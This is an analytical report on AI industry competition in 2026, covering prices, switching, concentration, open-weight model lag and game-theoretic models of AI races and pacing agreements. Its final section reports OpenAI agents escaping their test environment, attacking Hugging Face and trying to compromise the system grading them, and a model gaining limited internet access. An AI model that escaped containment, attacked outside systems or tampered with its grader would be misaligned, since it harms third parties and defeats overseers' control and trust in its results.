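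Cash lets a developer charge less than its costs to gain customers. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than its revenue, while cutting prices to increase its market share. It can do this only as long as investors keep funding its losses. In early December it was struggling to raise $20 billion, having earlier planned to raise $30 billion at a higher valuation. Google and Meta could pay for a price war out of their profits, which makes them more dangerous rivals than their model sales alone suggest.

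Legal capacity is the ability to fight lawsuits, pay settlements and comply with rules. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about a third of its revenue that year, to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Most start-ups could not have survived such a settlement. Compliance also favours large firms, because part of its cost is fixed. If safety tests and reports cost $20 million a year, they would take 20% of the revenue of a company with $100 million in annual sales, but only about 0.03% of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. Lawmakers can avoid much of this effect by exempting smaller firms. California's law on frontier AI, for example, imposes its strictest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

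Spending on lobbying has not matched success in the market. Meta reported spending about $24 million on US federal lobbying in 2024, compared with less than $2 million for OpenAI and less than $1 million for Anthropic, though much of Meta's lobbying concerned other subjects, such as social media. Lobbying can still benefit a company through lighter rules or better access to land and power, which would not show up quickly in market shares.

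Political access is also unreliable. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* reports that the US government briefly blocked the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, even though Anthropic was already the leading supplier to businesses. SpaceXAI's shares fell after the Democrats won the November 2026 elections, because investors associated the company with Elon Musk's ties to President Trump. Kharazian saw no evidence that SpaceXAI's business customers would leave for that reason.

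### Can the leaders raise their prices?

The two market leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, both charged more for new models in spring 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 cost considerably more than its predecessor, and OpenAI raised prices by up to 92% with GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026). A chip shortage may explain these increases just as well as market power does.

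The increases did not last. OpenAI's 80% cut came in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. Kharazian found that the average price of a token fell by a further 21% in one month that autumn. The research firm Morningstar estimates that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given quality fell 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026.

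Fable 5 was the best model on the market, but at its price most buyers decided that a cheaper model was good enough. In its first month, it made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses on Ramp bought from Anthropic, but 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models. This implies that a Fable token cost about twice as much as the average token from Anthropic's other models. Buyers were still willing to pay for expensive models, and the top models of Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for a combined 69.5% of spending in October.

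Margins are a better test of competition than falling prices, because the cost of producing an answer has fallen too. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), and spent about $2.4 billion on compute to serve paying customers. Its revenue was therefore almost seven times that cost. If customers had seen Claude and its rivals as identical, price competition should have brought that ratio much closer to one.

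Anthropic therefore has some power over its prices, but not enough to make large profits. Research, other compute, sales fees and staff cost more than the rest of its revenue, leaving an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year. OpenAI's losses are harder to interpret, because they could mean either that competition keeps its prices too low or that it is spending to gain market share now so it can raise prices later. That plan would work only if customers found it hard to leave.

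Many businesses are already prepared to leave a supplier because they use several. In October 2026, 56.8% of businesses on Ramp paid for AI, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8), which is half of those that paid for AI. Among large companies in the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 81% were using or testing at least three model families, up from 68% less than a year before.

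Complete changes of supplier seem to be much rarer. BigDATAwire's *Menlo Ventures Report* (2025) reports that in a mid-2025 Menlo survey of 150 technical leaders, only 11% had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Yet OpenAI's share of the market had halved since 2023. It could have lost share without losing many customers because the market was growing so fast. By Menlo's estimates, corporate spending on models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about half a year, while OpenAI's share fell from 34% to 25%. If those shares roughly match spending, OpenAI's sales rose from $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion, but most of the new spending went to its competitors.

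Consumers switch more readily. Mark Egan and three colleagues estimated from card payments that only 20 to 45% of paying customers were still with the same developer a year later, according to Market Business News. Switching increased when developers released major new models. Paying for several services at once became less common as each service could do more, so developers probably compete harder for each subscription.

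Contracts don't yet tie many businesses to an AI provider. In Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, businesses that had signed or seen agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic said that customers had more bargaining power than the AI companies and could get discounts. The largest customers have particular influence. Five of them provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing even one could hurt the company.

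Switching may become harder as AI becomes part of more business processes. ITPro reports that in a survey of 500 American executives by the software company Zapier, 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off its service the next day. A sudden shutdown is much harder to cope with than a price rise, which gives customers time to switch. But the result suggests that customers with a second supplier aren't always ready to use it.

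In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur expect AI developers to deliberately make it harder for customers to switch. They compared AI with railways, airlines and other industries that needed heavy investment, and found that the companies building the infrastructure rarely kept much of the profit. Business software companies did far better because their products were hard to replace. They therefore expect AI developers to seek profits from applications and close involvement in customers' work, since models alone are too easy to replace.

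Anthropic is already moving that way. According to Financial Express, more than half of its customers that spend at least $100,000 a year used both its platform and one of its applications in the third quarter of 2026, up from around 30% at the end of 2025. A customer can redirect requests from one model to another fairly quickly, but retraining staff who use Anthropic's applications every day would take longer.

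### The same few companies, with a changing leader

A market can have a different leader every year and still belong to the same few companies. Menlo's estimates of the corporate market show this happening:

| | 2023 | Mid-2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 25% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 32% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 20% | 21% |
| The three together | 69% | 77% | 88% |
| HHI, these three only | 2,693 | 2,049 | 2,770 |

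OpenAI lost almost half of its share, but the three companies' combined share rose by 19 percentage points. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index fell as OpenAI declined, then returned to about its old level as Anthropic took the lead. It stayed above the US threshold of 1,800 throughout, and the figures in the last row are lower bounds because they leave out other developers. The mid-2025 shares measure use and the late 2025 shares estimate spending, so the changes during 2025 are less certain than the overall direction.

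The executives surveyed by Andreessen Horowitz also expected these three developers to take 89% of their companies' spending on models in 2026, close to Menlo's figure of 88% for late 2025. The two investors disagree about which developer leads.

Competition between three developers may be enough to keep prices down for customers, as the price cuts in 2026 suggest. But a change of leader matters less to anyone worried about who makes the decisions in AI development if the next leader always comes from the same small group. The three could also gain market power together if they stopped competing hard on price, although none of them stopped for long in 2026.

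The group is not completely closed. SpaceXAI's share of businesses on Ramp rose by 2.2 percentage points in October 2026, to 6.3%, and Kharazian thinks it could repeat Anthropic's rise. He cites its popular coding tool and what he calls an immense compute advantage. SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five frontier developers at the end of 2025 and has since rented some to Anthropic, so its advantage is mainly over companies outside those five. One is the French developer Mistral, which fewer than 1% of businesses on Ramp paid in September.

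## How closely can developers with less compute follow the leaders?

In 2026 the capabilities of the best open-weight models were roughly four to eight months behind those of the best closed models, which customers can use but not download. Most of these open-weight models came from Chinese developers with far less compute than OpenAI or Anthropic. Followers save compute by copying methods and training on the leaders' outputs. Overtaking the leaders is much harder than following them, because the leaders can save compute in most of the same ways.

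### Where a follower can save compute

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined. To make up for that, a follower would have to get the same capability from a tenth of the compute, through savings that the leader lacks.

Of the ways to save compute, only better algorithms could directly put a follower ahead of the leaders. In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3, a model with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion of them for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, greatly reduces the arithmetic. Developers short of chips have a strong reason to look for such methods, and a failed idea wastes less compute because their training runs are smaller.

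But finding a better algorithm takes experiments, which use most of an AI developer's compute, so the leaders can test more ideas. They can also pay researchers more. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI developed many of the most important methods, including the Transformer (the design behind modern language models) and reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The Transformer also saves more compute in larger training runs, so it helped the leaders most.

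Copying a published method takes fewer resources than discovering it. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months and with little public information. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. Even a follower that knows exactly how to build a model may need three months to train it, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. The leaders can also copy the followers, especially those that publish their models.

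Chips of a given performance get cheaper every year, which helps everyone who can buy them. US export controls keep the best chips from Chinese developers, unless those developers smuggle them in or rent them abroad. A developer can also avoid pre-training by downloading an open-weight model and training it further. This skips the most expensive stage, but the developer then depends on another company continuing to publish strong models.

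### What a tenth of the compute can achieve

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, close to the rate implied by the estimate that its cost halves every eight months. The leader has 100 units of compute, the follower has ten, and neither buys more. The table shows what their compute is worth each year, measured by what the same amount could achieve at the start:

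| Year | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 300 | 30 |
| 2 | 900 | 90 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 270 |

The follower reaches the leader's original level of 100 after about 2.1 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 3). By then the leader has reached 1,000. The gap stays tenfold because both use the same improved algorithms.

Real developers also buy more chips. If both increase their compute fourfold a year, about as fast as training compute for leading models has grown, the value of their compute rises twelvefold:

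lag = ln(gap) ÷ ln(yearly growth) = ln 10 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 0.93 years

The lag falls to 11 months even though the follower still has a tenth of the leader's compute. A shorter lag can therefore mean that the whole field is moving faster, not that followers are gaining on the leaders.

The same formula gives a rough idea of how much compute followers must be saving. At twelvefold growth a year, an eight-month lag corresponds to a fivefold gap, and a four-month lag to a 2.3-fold gap. To stay that close with a tenth of the leader's compute, a follower would have to reduce the compute it needs by a further factor of two to four, in ways that don't help the leader.

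Real models suggest that a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability is a reasonable estimate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 2.1 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek trained V3 with 3.3 × 10^24, about a sixth as many, 21 months later. At the threefold rate, a developer could have matched GPT-4 with a seventh of its compute by then. V3 scored higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, so the compute needed probably fell somewhat faster.

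### Training on a stronger model's outputs

The extra saving most likely comes from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In the original method, the weaker model learns from the probability the stronger one assigns to every possible next token. Outsiders usually see only the finished text, so they train on that. This still gives them millions of good answers that they would otherwise have to produce themselves.

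DeepSeek showed how well this can work with R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. It trained several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models on 800,000 examples from R1, about 4 billion tokens in all. Epoch AI gives these results for a mathematics test (MATH) and a set of difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond):

| Model | Parameters used per token | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
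| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's ability in mathematics, but on the science questions it scored not far above the 25% that guessing would give. Distillation can therefore save an enormous amount of compute on a narrow skill but much less on general ability. Epoch AI guesses that it cuts the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, which is about the size of the missing factor but not enough to close a tenfold gap. A follower still needs reinforcement learning of its own, because a model learns some kinds of reasoning better by trial and error than from examples.

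Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of distilling Claude. It alleged that MiniMax alone collected at least 10 million exchanges. At around 10,000 tokens each, these would total 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used in its own experiment. If the allegation is true, MiniMax had easily enough data to improve a model. It is much harder to establish how much of the Chinese models' ability came from Claude. Epoch AI has even heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's outputs.

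### DeepSeek and Moonshot

The best-known figure about DeepSeek, that it built a frontier model for less than $6 million, is an estimate of the cost of renting chips for the main training of its V3 model. Mynavi News' *中国AIは本当にOpenAIに追いついたのか？* (2026) explains that this training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. That is about 2,000 chips running for two months. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, it comes to $5.576 million. The estimate leaves out experiments and salaries, and it is not what DeepSeek actually paid.

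Grogan gives the figure as the cost of R1, compares it with forecasts of $5 billion to $10 billion for a frontier training run, and concludes that large-scale pre-training gives a developer no lasting advantage. The comparison exaggerates the saving because it sets a follower's single training run against the projected cost of a leader's future run. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much training compute as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. Grogan's stronger evidence is that OpenAI used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Better training after that stage can clearly replace some pre-training, but it also needs compute and experiments.

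Moonshot, a company with roughly 300 employees, is a better test of how far a follower can get in 2026. In July it released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open-weight model so far. A week earlier, SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese developers were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Early assessments put K3 level with Claude Opus 4.8, but behind Anthropic's best model, Fable 5, and OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

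Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, then said that Moonshot's talented team had made up for much of its shortage of compute. He also pointed out that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad, so Moonshot may have had more compute than China's small share of the world's chips suggests. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* observes that Chinese developers can also use more of their compute for training, because AI caught on later in China.

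Distillation probably also helped. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thinks distillation alone cannot explain K3's results. thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, agrees, though he believes Moonshot clearly trained on Claude's outputs. He attributes much of the improvement to K3's size, which Moonshot will find hard to increase again soon.

Moonshot also has the backing of Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, and in June 2026 it was seeking $2 billion at a valuation of about $30 billion, according to Chen (2026), in *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. Its success shows that a developer can follow the leaders with much less compute, but it doesn't show that an ordinary start-up could.

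Chinese models are often cheap, but their price advantage shrinks when they are compared with models of similar quality. CAISI (2026), a US government centre that tests AI models, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens and OpenAI charged $4.50. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its total cost per benchmark ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. Kimi K3 uses so many tokens that an average task costs $0.94, only slightly less than the $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

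### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. To measure the lag on each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which no closed model was significantly better. It then averaged the gaps. The open-weight models were eight points behind on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

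The estimated lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch calculated each model's score many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of these calculations. If Epoch had instead required the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate, the lag would be six months.

Other measurements cover particular skills or use different tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined cyber skills in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, as did Epoch AI in a study listed in its *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, estimated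 the lag from the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long they would take a person.

| Source | What it measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla's estimate | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| AISI | Cyber skills | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | Cyber skills | 6–7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | about 8 |
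| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |

The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that four months is too optimistic. Developers can tune a model for public tests, on purpose or by accident, and open-weight developers seem to do this more. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind in CAISI's evaluation, which included private tests. The model almost matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but solved 44% of a private set of programming tasks, while GPT-5.5 solved 78%. CAISI's overall scores imply that on a task where DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance of success, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

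The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who tracks open-weight models, compares each one with closed models on the day its developer publishes it. On that basis, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind in November 2026, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, when the closed model it had matched was 93 days old. Release-day comparisons therefore show the gap at its smallest, while Epoch's daily average also counts the days between releases, when the gap grows.

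All these figures measure how long ago the leaders had the followers' current ability. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 emphasises that this is different from how long the followers will need to reach the leaders' current ability. The second period could be much longer if followers are about to run short of chips.

The trend is unclear. Epoch's average lag for open-weight models was three months from 2023 to October 2025, so the lag has grown slightly, but the British institute found that the lag in cyber skills had narrowed from between six and ten months. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months, which seems unlikely. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* finds that the gap moves in cycles,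 opening when a leader makes a breakthrough and closing as others work out how it did so. A trend measured during one part of the cycle may not last.

### Is a lag of a few months small enough?

For many uses it is. Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai had the five most-used models on OpenRouter in one week of July 2026, all of them open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). On Vercel's platform, open-weight models' share of tokens also rose quickly, but their share of spending remained much smaller:

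| Month in 2026 | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |
| September | over 71% | about 23% |

The June and July figures come from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), the August figures from TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, and the September figures from Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. Vercel values all tokens at the developers' list prices. The September shares imply that closed tokens cost, on average, about eight times as much as open-weight ones.

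Customers apparently use open-weight models for large amounts of routine work and pay more to use closed models for difficult tasks. Until June, open-weight models took traffic from the leaders but hardly any revenue. In July their share of spending more than doubled, almost entirely because of Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. Developers behind the leaders were starting to win work that customers had previously given only to closed models.

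Vercel's customers can switch models by changing one line of code, so they probably switch faster than most businesses. Large companies also care about reliability, technical support and where a supplier stores their data. Mynavi News notes that some cannot use Chinese models because of their rules on data and legal compliance.

A four-month lag can matter a lot in the most profitable part of the market. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* reports that a typical model's use on Vercel peaks within four weeks and has a half-life of about six weeks. At that rate, use of a four-month-old model would be about an eighth of its peak. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A follower that matches the best model from a few months earlier can limit what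 the leaders charge for ordinary work, but the leaders still earn most of the money from the newest abilities.

### Who can run the best open-weight models?

Very few people can run Kimi K3, although anyone may download it. Tom's Hardware reports that its parameters take up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's setup for serving it uses at least 64 AI chips. Renting 64 chips for a year would cost $1.3 million even at the H100's March 2026 price. On a widely used index, an open-weight model that fits on one chip scored 23 points below the top model, and the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below it.

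A university or medium-sized company will therefore usually pay a cloud provider to run a large open-weight model. Several providers can offer the same model, which keeps the price down and lets the customer switch if one stops offering it. But the compute still comes from the same few suppliers, as Narechania and Sitaraman warned. Microsoft, for example, offers open-weight models alongside OpenAI's. Open weights therefore weaken the model developers' hold on the market much more than they weaken the hyperscalers' hold.

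Followers can also stop publishing their models. Alibaba keeps its best models closed, and Meta released its Muse Spark model in April 2026 only as a service. If Moonshot and Z.ai kept their models closed too, the open-weight lag could grow by months even if Chinese developers stayed as close to the leaders.

### Why the leaders could pull away

The main reason to expect a growing lead is that AI may take over much of AI research. A developer with ten times the compute could then run ten times as many automated researchers, and more capable ones. So far talented people have partly made up for a shortage of chips, as they did at Moonshot, but that would become harder if AI could do their work.

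This would break the assumption that both sides benefit equally from better algorithms. Suppose the leader's AI researchers cut the compute it needs fivefold a year and it keeps their methods secret, while the follower manages only a threefold cut. A tenfold gap then becomes about 17-fold after one year and 28-fold after two, even if both buy chips at the same rate. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the gains from using AI in AI research were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected this to change within a few years.

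Private models could add to the lead. A developer that uses a model internally for three months before releasing it is three months further ahead than a comparison of public models would show, and other developers can't distill the model until they have access to it. In May 2026, Epoch AI listed a Google DeepMind mathematics system as unreleased. Governments can also cut off access, as the United States did with Fable 5 for three weeks in June 2026.

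Even so, there are reasons to doubt that the lead would grow without limit. Ten times as many AI researchers will not make ten times as much progress if they run out of good ideas or must wait for experiments to finish. Followers can also use AI researchers, including the leaders' models when these are for sale. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 was competitive with Fable 5 at writing code that makes AI chips run more efficiently, which is part of AI research.

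Keeping the best models private would also be expensive. If Anthropic held back a model while OpenAI released one just as good, Anthropic would lose customers and keep little secret. A leader could release a weaker version and keep the strongest for its own research, but competition may force it to release something close to its best. The danger of a lasting lead is therefore greatest if one developer gets so far ahead that its weaker version still beats everyone else's best model.

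## Would a market of a few large developers be more stable?

A few developers could probably reach a safety agreement more easily than many, and a regulator would have fewer of them to watch. But a small group of rivals won't necessarily slow down on its own. In 2026 the leading developers talked about slowing down together, but they slowed down only briefly and separately.

Four claims support the idea that a market of a few large developers would be more stable. Developers with fewer competitors would cut fewer corners on safety, a smaller group could more easily keep an agreement, regulators would have fewer companies to oversee, and large firms could afford more safety work and would have more to lose from a disaster. Each claim could be right even if the others are wrong.

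### Do fewer racers cut fewer corners?

In the best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a less capable team can still win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

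The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, and enmity (e) measures how much a team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival's working AI. The cost is a higher chance of disaster if it wins. Each of n equal teams wins with probability 1/n, so this cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

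s = µ/(e × n)

If µ and e are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 when there are two teams and 0.2 when there are five, which raises the probability of disaster from 50% to 80%. Each team in a larger group is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With enmity at 0.5, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

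| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams always makes the race more dangerous when skill matters little, but makes it slightly safer when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In the latter case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

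The model mostly supports the first claim, but it describes a single race with one winner. Real developers release models every few months, can respond to one another, and can earn billions of dollars in second place.

Later work is more mixed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry's resources among more firms pushes those firms towards speed. The paper's own analysis divides the pressure to race into three sources: a firm's impatience, the risk it imposes on others and competition with its rivals. Having fewer firms mainly reduces competition, so a single impatient firm that ignored the harm to outsiders could still go too fast.

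The number of racers may matter even less if a catastrophe would ruin all of them. A developer that expects a rival to go ahead anyway then faces much the same danger whether or not it holds back, so its decision depends mainly on the prize for coming first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds this effect in a race like the one between the United States and China, and argues that it also holds with more than two racers.

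In contrast, *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that the risk falls on the developer that takes it. Developers that skip safety procedures move faster, but a setback can cost them everything they have gained. Which assumption is better depends on the kind of accident. A faulty product mostly hurts the company that sold it and its customers, while loss of control over a very powerful model could hurt everyone.

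The distance between rivals may also matter more than their number. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development under three levels of private risk, and falling behind drove them towards unsafe choices. A laboratory game is weak evidence about company boards, but if they respond the same way, a market with only three developers could still push the two that are behind towards unsafe development.

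### Do close rivals restrain or provoke each other?

In the version of the *Racing to the Precipice* model where everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity, so it takes less care when a rival is close. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.25 gives a safety level of 0.5, while a lead of 0.05 gives only 0.1.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how close rivals might restrain each other instead. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a constant speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind its rival always races. Firms that are level both wait for safety research to catch up, unless they are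 already too far beyond it.

Starting level with safety, both firms earn more by pacing than by racing only if:

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Here λ is the effective yearly risk of disaster from racing, and α − β is the rate at which each firm's profits grow when both race. If profits would grow by 20% a year and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, the risk must be at least 10% a year. At low risk, the firms race. At intermediate risk, they may race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. Racing stops being an equilibrium only at high risk.

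A 10% yearly chance of destroying the whole business is a very high threshold for caution, and it is that high because the firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also cared about harm to society. Faster safety research also makes pacing easier to sustain, but it never completely removes the possibility of a race.

The two models also have different implications for secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make pacing harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. The results differ because firms can react to each other in a long contest but not in a single race. In either case, a team that learns a rival is close has another reason to cut safety, but in a long contest this knowledge also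 lets it respond if the rival breaks its word. AI development looks more like a long contest, so openness probably helps, unless one developer is about to gain a lead that nobody can reverse.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes competition can spread caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works better for the leading company, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

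thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. Amodei accepts that a company can also set an example from second place, which weakens the safety case for leading. He does have one good example from 2026. When Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like that of its own employees, OpenAI soon made the same promise.

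### Can fewer firms keep an agreement more easily?

Suppose n equal firms agree to develop AI slowly. Together they earn V each period, so each gets V/n. A firm that breaks the agreement takes all of V for one period. The others then start racing too, and nobody makes a profit afterwards.

The discount factor, δ, is the value a firm gives to a dollar in the next period compared with a dollar now. Keeping the agreement is worth:

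V/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = V/(n(1 − δ))

Breaking it is worth V. Keeping it therefore pays when V/(n(1 − δ)) is at least V, which simplifies to:

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain an agreement, five need 0.8 and twenty need 0.95. A firm in a larger group has to be more patient because it gets a smaller share of the gains from the agreement, while the reward for breaking it stays the same.

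A period in this calculation lasts as long as it takes the other firms to notice a breach and respond. Suppose a firm values a dollar next year at 60 cents today. If the others need a year to notice, its discount factor is 0.6, too low for an agreement between five firms. If they need three months, the factor is 0.6^(1/4), or 0.88, which is high enough for five firms. If they need one month, it is 0.96, which is high enough even for twenty. Faster inspections can therefore stabilise an agreement more than a merger between its members would.

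The calculation changes if the firm that breaks the agreement gains a lasting lead. Let ℓ be the share of V that it keeps in every later period. The condition becomes:

δ ≥ (1 − 1/n)/(1 − ℓ)

| Firms | No lasting lead | Lead worth 10% of V | Lead worth 20% of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | Impossible |
| 20 | 0.95 | Impossible | Impossible |

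Once the lasting lead is worth as much as the firm's share of the agreement, the firm gains by cheating however patient it is, so the agreement becomes impossible. With two firms, that threshold is half of V.

If AI systems take over most AI research, a head start of a few months could keep growing, which would be a serious problem for agreements between developers. A small group can tolerate a larger lead than a big one, but a developer that expects to win the whole market would break an agreement even with a single rival.

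### What did the developers do in 2026?

In July 2026, the leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

The same month, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, most of them running an unreleased research model, escaped the environment meant to contain them during a cybersecurity test. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. OpenAI paused its reinforcement learning and its work on the next Astra model.

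Developers slowed down three times in the following months:

| Developer | Date in 2026 | What it paused or delayed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August, for two weeks | Some reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training and testing of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| Anthropic | From November to January or later | Pre-training of its next model | To improve security and alignment |

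In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI gives the dates of its second pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after that pause began and ten days after Amodei had called on the industry to slow down. The release shows that Anthropic didn't wait for OpenAI, but not that it sped up to take advantage, since it had presumably finished training the model before the pause began.

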